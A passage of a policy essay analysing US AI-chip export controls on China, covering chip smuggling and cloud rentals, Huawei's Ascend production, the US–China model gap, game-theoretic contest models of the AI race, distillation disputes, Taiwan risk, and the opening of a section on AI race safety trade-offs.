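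Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average. A server with eight high-end Nvidia chips costs about $400,000, while an ordinary server costs a small fraction of that. The average jumped in 2026 and is now higher than the average for servers going to the United States. Licensed H200s are unlikely to explain this, since they would normally come from the United States, not Malaysia.

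SemiAnalysis estimates that this trade will be worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips. Those chips would be equivalent to 220,000 H100s if they were all H200s, or 550,000 if they were all B300s.

Even 220,000 B300s would draw only about 0.45 gigawatts, less than a third of the SemiAnalysis total. The rest must come from earlier years, other routes or errors in the private data. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. They also compare the number of chips leaving Nvidia's suppliers with the number they can find in data centres outside China, but small errors can greatly change the result. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026. If analysts overlooked 5 percent of them outside China, almost 300,000 legal chips would appear to be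 missing.

Earlier estimates also varied widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro over an alleged smuggling scheme involving $2.5 billion in server sales.

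Huang has changed his position on smuggling. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026, after Nvidia had reinstated him as chief executive, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He was speaking under oath (Bourg, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties*).

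Huang still denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under suspicion, had smuggled chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Huang's testimony makes it hard to argue that smuggling is a myth, but it doesn't help determine whether the number of smuggled chips is closer to 100,000 or a million.

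### Chips rented abroad

Chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud may be just as important. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and imports, but not of how much compute its companies rent. Cloud companies do not publish the figure. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government was still trying to map these rentals in August 2026. The review followed the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which had drawn attention to the practice.

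Individual deals can be large. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Those chips provide nearly 6,000 H100-equivalents of compute, several times what DeepSeek used to train V3 and about seven times the US licensing threshold in force since November 2026.

The new rule may already be reducing the supply. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused loans for some data centres. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. But SemiAnalysis says a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

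### Huawei's chips

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia will make about four times as many chips, and they will be roughly seven times as powerful on average. In total computing power, Huawei's output will equal 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Nvidia's will equal 23 million.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations a second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many as the 950 when both use 4-bit numbers. If the better version of the 950 costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does only 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

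Part of Huawei's problem is that it relies on SMIC to make its chips, and SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. SMIC also has to print some layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects.

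The share of chips that work, called the yield, falls quickly as chips get larger. A simple formula is

Y = e^(−D × A)

Y is the yield, D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of pieces measuring 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45 percent of those measuring 400. The defect rate is only an example, but the sizes are those of the pieces of silicon in Huawei's 910C and 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller size to improve its yield. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year.

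SMIC could still make enough silicon for many more Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If it used them all for Ascends, they would yield tens of millions of processor dies a year. Huawei's 1.5 million chips need only about 3 million dies, because each chip contains two.

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. The United States restricted sales of it to China in December 2024, after Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the memory it can get:

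| Ascend chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably made in China |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The type of memory affects what a chip is good for. To write an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters again for every new token, although it can share each reading among several users. The 950DT can read 40 gigabytes of parameters 100 times a second, while the 950PR can read them only 40 times. Processing a user's question takes more arithmetic and less reading, so Huawei designed the 950PR for that.

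Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, but other Chinese chip designers want its memory too.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. At 2.5 H100s per B300, the upper figure is 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's figure omits other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, so China's total domestic output is somewhat higher than Huawei's.

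In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could supply, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

### What a satellite can see

Satellite images offer a check on these estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so they measured the cooling equipment on the roofs to calculate how much power the servers could use. They excluded one group of buildings with too few cooling units for AI chips. The other four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

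They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. Water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that one building was running, and another image showed blurred fan blades, as if the fans were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use. They used Huawei's sales records to infer which of its chips were probably inside, because operators usually install chips about four months after buying them.

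Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, or about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

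Horinger doesn't show China's total compute, since the country could spread its chips among many smaller sites. But it does suggest that China's abundant electricity has not made up for its shortage of good chips.

### Training and running models on Ascends

Huawei's Ascend chips have been more useful for running models than for training the best ones. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascends, but they could not complete a training run; DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's programming software is much less mature than Nvidia's. By December 2026, however, Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, the company told the Chinese technology site TechNode.

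Some Chinese companies say they can also train large models on domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. A cluster that size could plausibly supply enough compute. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024. Even if each domestic chip did only a quarter as much useful work as an H100, 50,000 of them could perform that many operations in about three months. Keeping them all working together for that long is harder, as DeepSeek's experience with R2 suggests.

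### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between American and Chinese models looks very small when people compare their answers directly. On the website Arena, users see two anonymous answers to the same question and choose the better one. If a model scores d points more than its opponent, it should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 and the best Chinese model less than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Stanford University's AI Index. A model with a 300-point lead wins about 85 percent of head-to-head comparisons. DeepSeek's R1 matched the top American model in February 2025, according to the index as reported by AEI, a conservative think tank. By March 2026 an Anthropic model was ahead by 2.7 percent. At scores of around 1,500, that is about 40 points, enough to win 56 percent of the time.

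The gap in months is the time Chinese developers take to match an American score. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, and never less than four. In April Kyle Chan put the lag at "several months or more" and said that American models had a clear lead in writing software and carrying out long tasks. Arena's users mostly ask for short answers, so they may not notice that difference. In November Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

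A seven-month lag can reflect a large gap in compute. If training compute for the best models grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make it 2.8 times as effective, the leaders' effective compute grows 14-fold a year. A model seven months behind then has a little over a fifth of the leader's effective compute. Chinese developers can reach that level even though Huawei makes less than a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because they also use Nvidia chips and American companies divide their compute among several developers and many customers.

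Chinese developers may also save compute through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic, which competes with them, wants the US government to stop them from distilling American models and to tighten chip controls. If the government does both at once and Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which policy caused it.

*Two Loops* (2026), by the congressional commission on China (USCC), credits American companies' advantage in compute for keeping their best models ahead, but finds that the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025 despite the controls. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have caught up completely, though a shortage of money could also have held them back.

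Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all spoken publicly about their limited access to compute. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If compute alone determined its schedule, a doubled interval would mean that about half of its development compute is abroad. This inference is rough because Moonshot could train smaller models or rent more chips in China, and it has a reason to exaggerate the harm if it wants Washington to relax the rule.

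### What would China have bought without controls?

To measure the effect of the controls, analysts have to estimate how many chips China would have bought without them. One starting point is Nvidia's sales before the October 2022 rules took full effect, when China accounted for about 20 to 25 percent of the company's data centre revenue. The same share of its 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents. But American demand has grown enormously since 2022, and Chinese demand might not have grown as fast.

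Budgets give a second estimate. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, which would still be 15 to 20 percent of the American level. If half of that were spent on B300s at $40,000 each, China would get about 1.7 million chips, or 4.3 million H100-equivalents. This estimate may be too low, because companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips.

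Huawei's chips and the smuggled chips in SemiAnalysis's trade figures total 1.1 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A million licensed H200s would raise the upper figure to 2.4 million. On these numbers, the controls cut China's new compute in 2026 by 45 to 80 percent, not counting chips rented abroad. If Chinese companies rent a million H100-equivalents or more, their developers lose much less compute.

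The Institute for Progress, which favours tight controls, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or illegally. It estimated that the ratio would fall below four if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a less powerful Blackwell chip that Nvidia had proposed for China. The size of the drop depends partly on assumptions about how many B30As China would buy.

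While chip factories are sold out, making more chips for China would also leave fewer for American companies. The Institute for Progress reports that some customers were offering twice the normal price for manufacturing capacity in 2026. It concludes that most of the capacity used to make H200s for China would otherwise have produced chips for the United States, where about 75 percent of the world's AI compute is located. Lifting the controls could therefore narrow the compute gap by increasing China's supply of chips and reducing America's.

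Analysts also have to estimate how many chips Huawei would make and sell under looser controls, or none. The Institute for Progress expects H200 imports to add to China's supply without replacing many domestic chips, which is plausible while Huawei sells everything it can make. But if the United States had never imposed controls, Huawei could have ordered chips from TSMC and memory from South Korea. It might then have produced far more Ascend chips, or sold far fewer because its customers preferred Nvidia.

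## Do export controls slow the race or intensify it?

Export controls probably both slow the race and intensify it. They slow Chinese AI development by making good chips scarce and expensive, but they have also given China more reason to replace American technology and to restrict exports of its own. So far, the evidence for the slowdown is better than the evidence for a rise in spending. Economists disagree about whether the controls increase or reduce innovation at the Chinese companies they restrict.

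### A contest with one side handicapped

In the contest model, export controls that make a rival's compute more expensive make that rival less efficient. When two equally efficient sides compete for a $400 billion prize, each spends $100 billion. If controls make the follower half as efficient as the leader, each side spends about $89 billion, and at a quarter of the leader's efficiency, each spends $64 billion. The follower spends less because each dollar improves its odds by less, and the leader can spend less because its rival is weaker.

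Controls can also make winning worth more to the follower. A government that has lost access to one foreign technology may fear what a hostile country with much better AI could do to it next. If the follower is half as efficient but winning is now worth twice as much to it, the leader spends $100 billion and the follower $200 billion.

| Situation | Leader spends | Follower spends | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected net gain | Follower's capability (100 = without controls) |
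|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% | $100 billion | 100 |
| Follower half as efficient | $89 billion | $89 billion | 67% | $178 billion | 44 |
| Follower a quarter as efficient | $64 billion | $64 billion | 80% | $256 billion | 16 |
| Half as efficient, winning worth about 15% more to it | $93 billion | $107 billion | 63% | $161 billion | 54 |
| Half as efficient, winning worth twice as much to it | $100 billion | $200 billion | 50% | $100 billion | 100 |

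If controls alarm the follower enough that it values winning only about 15 percent more, they no longer reduce the two sides' combined spending. The follower still has only about half the capability it would have had without controls. Controls can therefore increase spending while slowing the follower. The follower recovers all the lost capability only if it values winning twice as much as before.

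The effect of export controls on the race depends on whether they discourage China or alarm it. China's total spending on AI is a poor guide to which is happening, because growing commercial demand also raises it. China's willingness to pay extra for independence from American suppliers is a better guide.

### Turning down permitted chips

China has limited its companies' purchases of Nvidia chips even when the US government was willing to allow them. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials then questioned Nvidia about security risks in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

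The same thing happened with the more powerful H200. The United States opened it to licensed sales in January 2026, but Beijing did not begin to relax its own restrictions until July. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance had to say how many chips they wanted and why, and officials were considering a total below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the companies had asked for more than twice that many. They could use the H200s only to train models and had to run those models on Chinese chips, according to *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026).

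By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing required most of those chips to stay outside mainland China. At that point Beijing was limiting H200 imports more than Washington was.

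In 2026, Beijing limited how many H200s Chinese companies could buy, giving up some compute to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it had allowed the imports to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. This fits the idea that US controls alarmed China, but a government might do much the same simply to protect a young industry.

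The controls have also made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips. Before 2022 an internet company had little reason to buy a worse chip from a domestic supplier, but now it has to consider that Washington could cut off the better one at any time. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that this has made China's push for its own chips better coordinated. Large orders give Huawei money to develop its next chip, and its customers' engineers find faults in its software.

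### Controls in the other direction

China has answered several American measures with export controls of its own, often within days.

| American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory, and 140 more organisations on the Entity List | 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: much higher tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for exports of seven rare earth metals and magnets containing them |
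| 30 September 2025: Affiliates Rule | 9 October 2025: wider rare earth controls, covering some goods made abroad |
| 2026: Pentagon blacklists dozens of Chinese companies | June 2026: export controls on 10 American companies, and almost 50 barred from government contracts |

*The missing half of Trump's AI strategy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) is the source for the June 2026 measures. Rare earths give China its strongest leverage because it refines about 90 percent of the world's supply, and manufacturers need them for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China's October 2025 rules copied an American method, under which a foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the products' value. The usual threshold under the American rule is 25 percent.

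The timing suggests that each government was reacting to the other, as in an arms race. But tariffs prompted the April 2025 measures, so chip controls did not cause the whole dispute. Retaliation also made the United States back down, first on the H20 and then on the Affiliates Rule, which it suspended in return for a pause in China's October rules.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would require a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that developers have already published. American companies do not depend on Chinese models as they do on Chinese rare earths, so the rule would do them little immediate harm. It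 could matter more to countries that build on Chinese AI, if Chinese developers stop releasing their best models. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, so the draft is not purely retaliation.

### Efficiency under scarcity

A shortage of good chips has also pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of the ones they have. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose slow connections to each other could leave them idle. It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic, and arranged the work so that chips exchanged one batch of data while calculating on another. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites this as an example of innovation countering a restriction. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the same adjustment in Chinese model development more generally.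 Abiri cites a Brookings Institution article that goes further, arguing that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress.

DeepSeek alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. The company published its methods, so American developers could use them too. In the contest model, an efficiency gain that both sides share does not change the odds. Researchers also need compute to find better methods, because they have to test many ideas that fail. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, therefore calls algorithmic progress a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it. If a new method makes every chip twice as useful, the country with more chips gains more capability from it.

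### Money without machines

China still does not have enough advanced chips, despite spending more. It cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines at any price, and its memory makers cannot yet replace the foreign memory that the controls cut off. Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* cites estimates that fewer than half the chips from an advanced Chinese process were usable, compared with about 90 percent at leading foreign factories. If only 45 percent work, each usable chip takes twice as much silicon and factory time as it would at 90 percent.

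A subsidy can cover the extra cost, but it cannot quickly produce more machines or memory. The contest model leaves out this limit because it assumes that a country's last dollar buys as much capability as its first. When machines or memory limit production, doubling the budget may mostly push up prices and wages. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's total computing output will fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

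China also wanted self-sufficiency before the controls, as its first chip fund shows. In 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025. The second chip fund, in 2019, was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third, in 2024, was 69 percent larger than the second. State funding grew somewhat faster after the 2022 controls, but it was already growing quickly. The United States had restricted the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei before the second fund opened, so the 2019 increase may also partly be a reaction to US restrictions.

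The controls may therefore have changed Chinese companies' plans more than the government's. Beijing had been trying for years to get companies to buy domestic chips, and the controls gave them a reason to.

### What happened to restricted companies

Economists have better data on earlier export controls than on those covering AI chips. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when the US government put Chinese companies on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It compared American suppliers of those companies with American firms of similar size in the same industries that exported to other Chinese customers, from three years before each listing to three years after.

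US suppliers stopped selling to the listed Chinese companies, as the government intended. They also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers who were not on the lists, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell the products or be listed next. They did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the ones they lost. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to similar firms. In the 20 trading days after a listing, the average supplier lost 2.5 percent of its market value, or $857 million, for a total of about $130 billion across 156 suppliers.

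The listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign firms that already supplied them also sold more. But the number of suppliers doesn't measure their quality. A company that replaces Nvidia with Huawei still has one chip supplier but may have much less compute.

Other evidence suggests that the replacements were often worse. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones. The three researchers work for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They estimate that listing cut a company's revenue by 58 percent, its assets by 36 percent and its employment by 33 percent, but did not significantly affect its solvency. Some of the decline may not be real, because the data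 cannot show whether a listed company moved business to a new, unlisted one.

Two careful studies of innovation reach opposite results. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian products with military uses. The government had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review, which allowed a comparison between Chinese importers of the restricted products and importers of the dropped ones. The restricted importers bought much less from the United States and did not fully replace those purchases from elsewhere. They spent 49 percent more on research and applied for 41 percent more patents. Their Chinese suppliers applied for more than four times as many patents related to the restricted products.

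*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, matched companies on the Entity List with unlisted ones that had similar patent records. Listed companies applied for 9.9 percent fewer patents, or 14 percent fewer after an adjustment for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors.

The difference may come from the kind of restriction. The 2007 rule mainly took away products, which a company can try to reinvent. The Entity List also disrupts research partnerships, which are harder to replace. Cao and colleagues did find a modest rise in patents in Chinese fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, much as Liu and colleagues found among suppliers. That matters for AI because China most needs progress from the suppliers of its chip factories. But patents are a weak measure of that progress,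 since a company can file hundreds without getting closer to a working lithography machine.

The study closest to the present dispute is *Throwing sand in the chips* (2026), by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino of the European Commission's research service. It uses monthly trade figures from 2017 to August 2024 to examine four rounds of US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent. But equipment exports to China from other countries rose by an average of 66 percent, worth about $11.5 billion a year. The EU's rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent.

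Some of the increase in China's purchases of chipmaking equipment was probably stockpiling by factories that expected tighter rules. The stockpiling still gave them machines they can use for years. In this case the controls slowed China's access to chips but sped up its purchases of the equipment to make them, mainly because US allies had not introduced equally broad controls.

### The cost to American companies

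Chip companies need large markets to pay for research. If a company spends $10 billion to develop a chip and sells 10 million of them, each chip has to bring in $1,000 to cover development. If controls take away a fifth of the sales, each remaining chip has to bring in $1,250. The company can raise prices, earn less or spend less on the next chip. ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, makes this argument against the controls in *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023).

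Individual companies' losses can be large. In 2025 Nvidia expected restrictions on the H20 to cost it $8 billion in sales in a single quarter, according to figures that Abiri cites. But its quarterly revenue almost doubled over the following year, because American companies wanted more AI chips than it could make. The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied, by contrast, could not find new customers. Makers of chipmaking equipment depend more on China than Nvidia does, and losing the Chinese market could hurt Nvidia too if the AI boom ended.

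CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence that controls had hurt the ability of 30 leading American and allied chip companies to innovate, based on their research spending, patents and investor calls since 2017. By some measures, the companies affected by the 2022 rules did better than the others. But the AI boom could have hidden a loss, and the study cannot show how much more these companies would have spent on research if they had kept their Chinese sales.

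CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of Crosignani's co-authors, argues that controls should be judged by how American firms stand relative to foreign competitors, not by lost sales. The contest model supports part of this. If controls halve the follower's efficiency but also reduce the leader's by 5 percent, the leader's chance of winning is still about 66 percent, compared with 67 percent if its own efficiency is unaffected. The leader would lose much more if another country sold China what the leader withholds, as European and Japanese equipment makers did.

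Controls can also harm the leader directly. In June 2026 the Trump administration used them to restrict Anthropic's most capable models. Because the order covered every foreigner, including those in the United States, Anthropic effectively had to shut the models off worldwide, according to Lawfare. The government withdrew the order in less than three weeks. Such disruptions may become more common as controls spread. The share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

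### Copying a model through its answers

Chip export controls do not stop Chinese developers from distilling American models over the internet. To do this, a developer sends the American model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the weaker model can learn those steps too.

Training a model on another model's answers takes very little compute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled about 16 billion tokens. Training a model like DeepSeek's V3 on them once would take about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 16 billion tokens), roughly a thousandth of what it took to train V3.

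Distillation works best on a model that is already good, and building one takes far more compute than distillation does. Anthropic therefore argues that tighter chip controls would also make distillation less useful. It is unclear how much of Chinese models' ability comes from copying. Anthropic describes distillation as one of the main reasons they have kept up, but it has a commercial interest in that explanation, since it loses customers to cheaper models trained on its own models' outputs.

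In the contest model, distillation reduces spending because the leader has less reason to invest when part of each improvement helps its rival. Suppose the follower is half as efficient as the leader but gets a fifth of whatever capability the leader builds for free. Each side then spends about $69 billion instead of $89 billion, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 67 to 59 percent. Stopping distillation would protect the leader's advantage but lead both sides to spend more.

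Preventing distillation would also be hard. American companies can close suspicious accounts, limit how many questions a customer asks and hide their models' reasoning, but a distiller's questions can look like those of an ordinary large customer. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that this kind of distillation is illegal and to let American developers share information about it. By May 2026, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

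### The dispute over tighter controls

Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped distillation, chip smuggling and remote access, and closed gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It says a large lead would let democracies set the rules for AI and give developers time for safety work, while a close race would push developers to release models too early. Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter restrictions, because its Chinese competitors would have less compute.

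Its paper has much less on how China might respond to falling two years behind. It predicts that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. In the model's terms, it assumes that controls lower China's efficiency without greatly raising what winning is worth to China. That may be right if Beijing already values AI as highly as it can. Otherwise, China could respond to a larger American lead by trying harder to catch up.

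Nvidia argues instead that licensed sales preserve American influence and that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). The company gains if the government agrees. At Jensen Huang's Senate hearing in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of raising profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

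Software can tie customers to a chipmaker, as Nvidia argues, since developers who write for Nvidia's chips have to redo some of that work to use Huawei's. But the H200 episode weakens Nvidia's case, because Beijing reserved part of the market for domestic chips even after Washington offered China a good American one. Nvidia can reply that Beijing did so because years of controls had made American suppliers look unreliable. Even if that is true, lifting the controls now might not restore trust, because a later president could bring them back.

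The Cairo Review essay argues that controls leave both countries worse off. Its author, Paul Triolo, works for a consultancy that advises companies on China. The essay puts the cost to the global chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and also cites the damage from China's rare earth restrictions. It says the controls hinder international safety rules, which cannot work without China.

In the contest model, both countries can lose if controls halve China's efficiency but also alarm it enough to double the value it places on winning. The leader's expected gain is then $100 billion, the same as without controls, so any lost sales or retaliation leave it worse off, and China spends twice as much for the same odds. If alarm raises the value China places on winning by only 15 percent, the leader's expected gain is $161 billion, and controls hurt it only if lost sales and retaliation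 cost it more than $61 billion.

The essay and Anthropic's paper also differ on the military benefit of controls. The Cairo Review says China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the country's armed forces. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI and has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both could be true, because an army can use a civilian company's model without helping to build it, especially if anyone can download it.

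### The risk over Taiwan

The essay also warns that controls make a conflict over Taiwan more likely. It argues that Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it believed that American companies were using chips from TSMC's factories there to get close to artificial general intelligence. Controls could add to the temptation by making China less dependent on TSMC's best chips. China would then lose less if the factories stopped, while American developers would lose most of their supply.

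Suppose, in the contest model, that China is half as efficient as the United States and expects to net $44 billion from a $400 billion contest. A war that also halved American efficiency would make the two sides equal again and raise China's expected gain to $100 billion. The extra $56 billion is far less than a war would cost a country that exports more than $3.5 trillion of goods a year. The argument works only if Chinese leaders think that losing the AI race would threaten the state itself.

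China would still lose a great deal if TSMC halted production, because TSMC makes chips for Chinese phones and other products that the export controls do not cover. Chinese military pressure on Taiwan was growing before 2022, for reasons unrelated to AI. There is no public evidence that the controls have changed Beijing's plans.

Anthropic expects a large American lead to deter China, but deterrence would begin only once the United States had that lead, and China could still act before then. If Chinese leaders believed that the lead was close and would be permanent, they would have the strongest reason to act just before it arrived. Selling China more chips would narrow the gap and might ease that fear, but it would also strengthen the armed forces that threaten Taiwan.

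## Could the two countries agree to slow down, and could control of compute enforce it?

The United States and China could both gain by slowing down together if each believes that racing risks a disaster that would hurt them both, and if each can catch the other cheating early enough to respond. Compute is the easiest part of AI development to check, but most of the tools for checking it still need years of work. Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either one develops AI.

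### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e, the "enmity", measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

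Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With µ = 1.5, the model gives these probabilities of a disaster:

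| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

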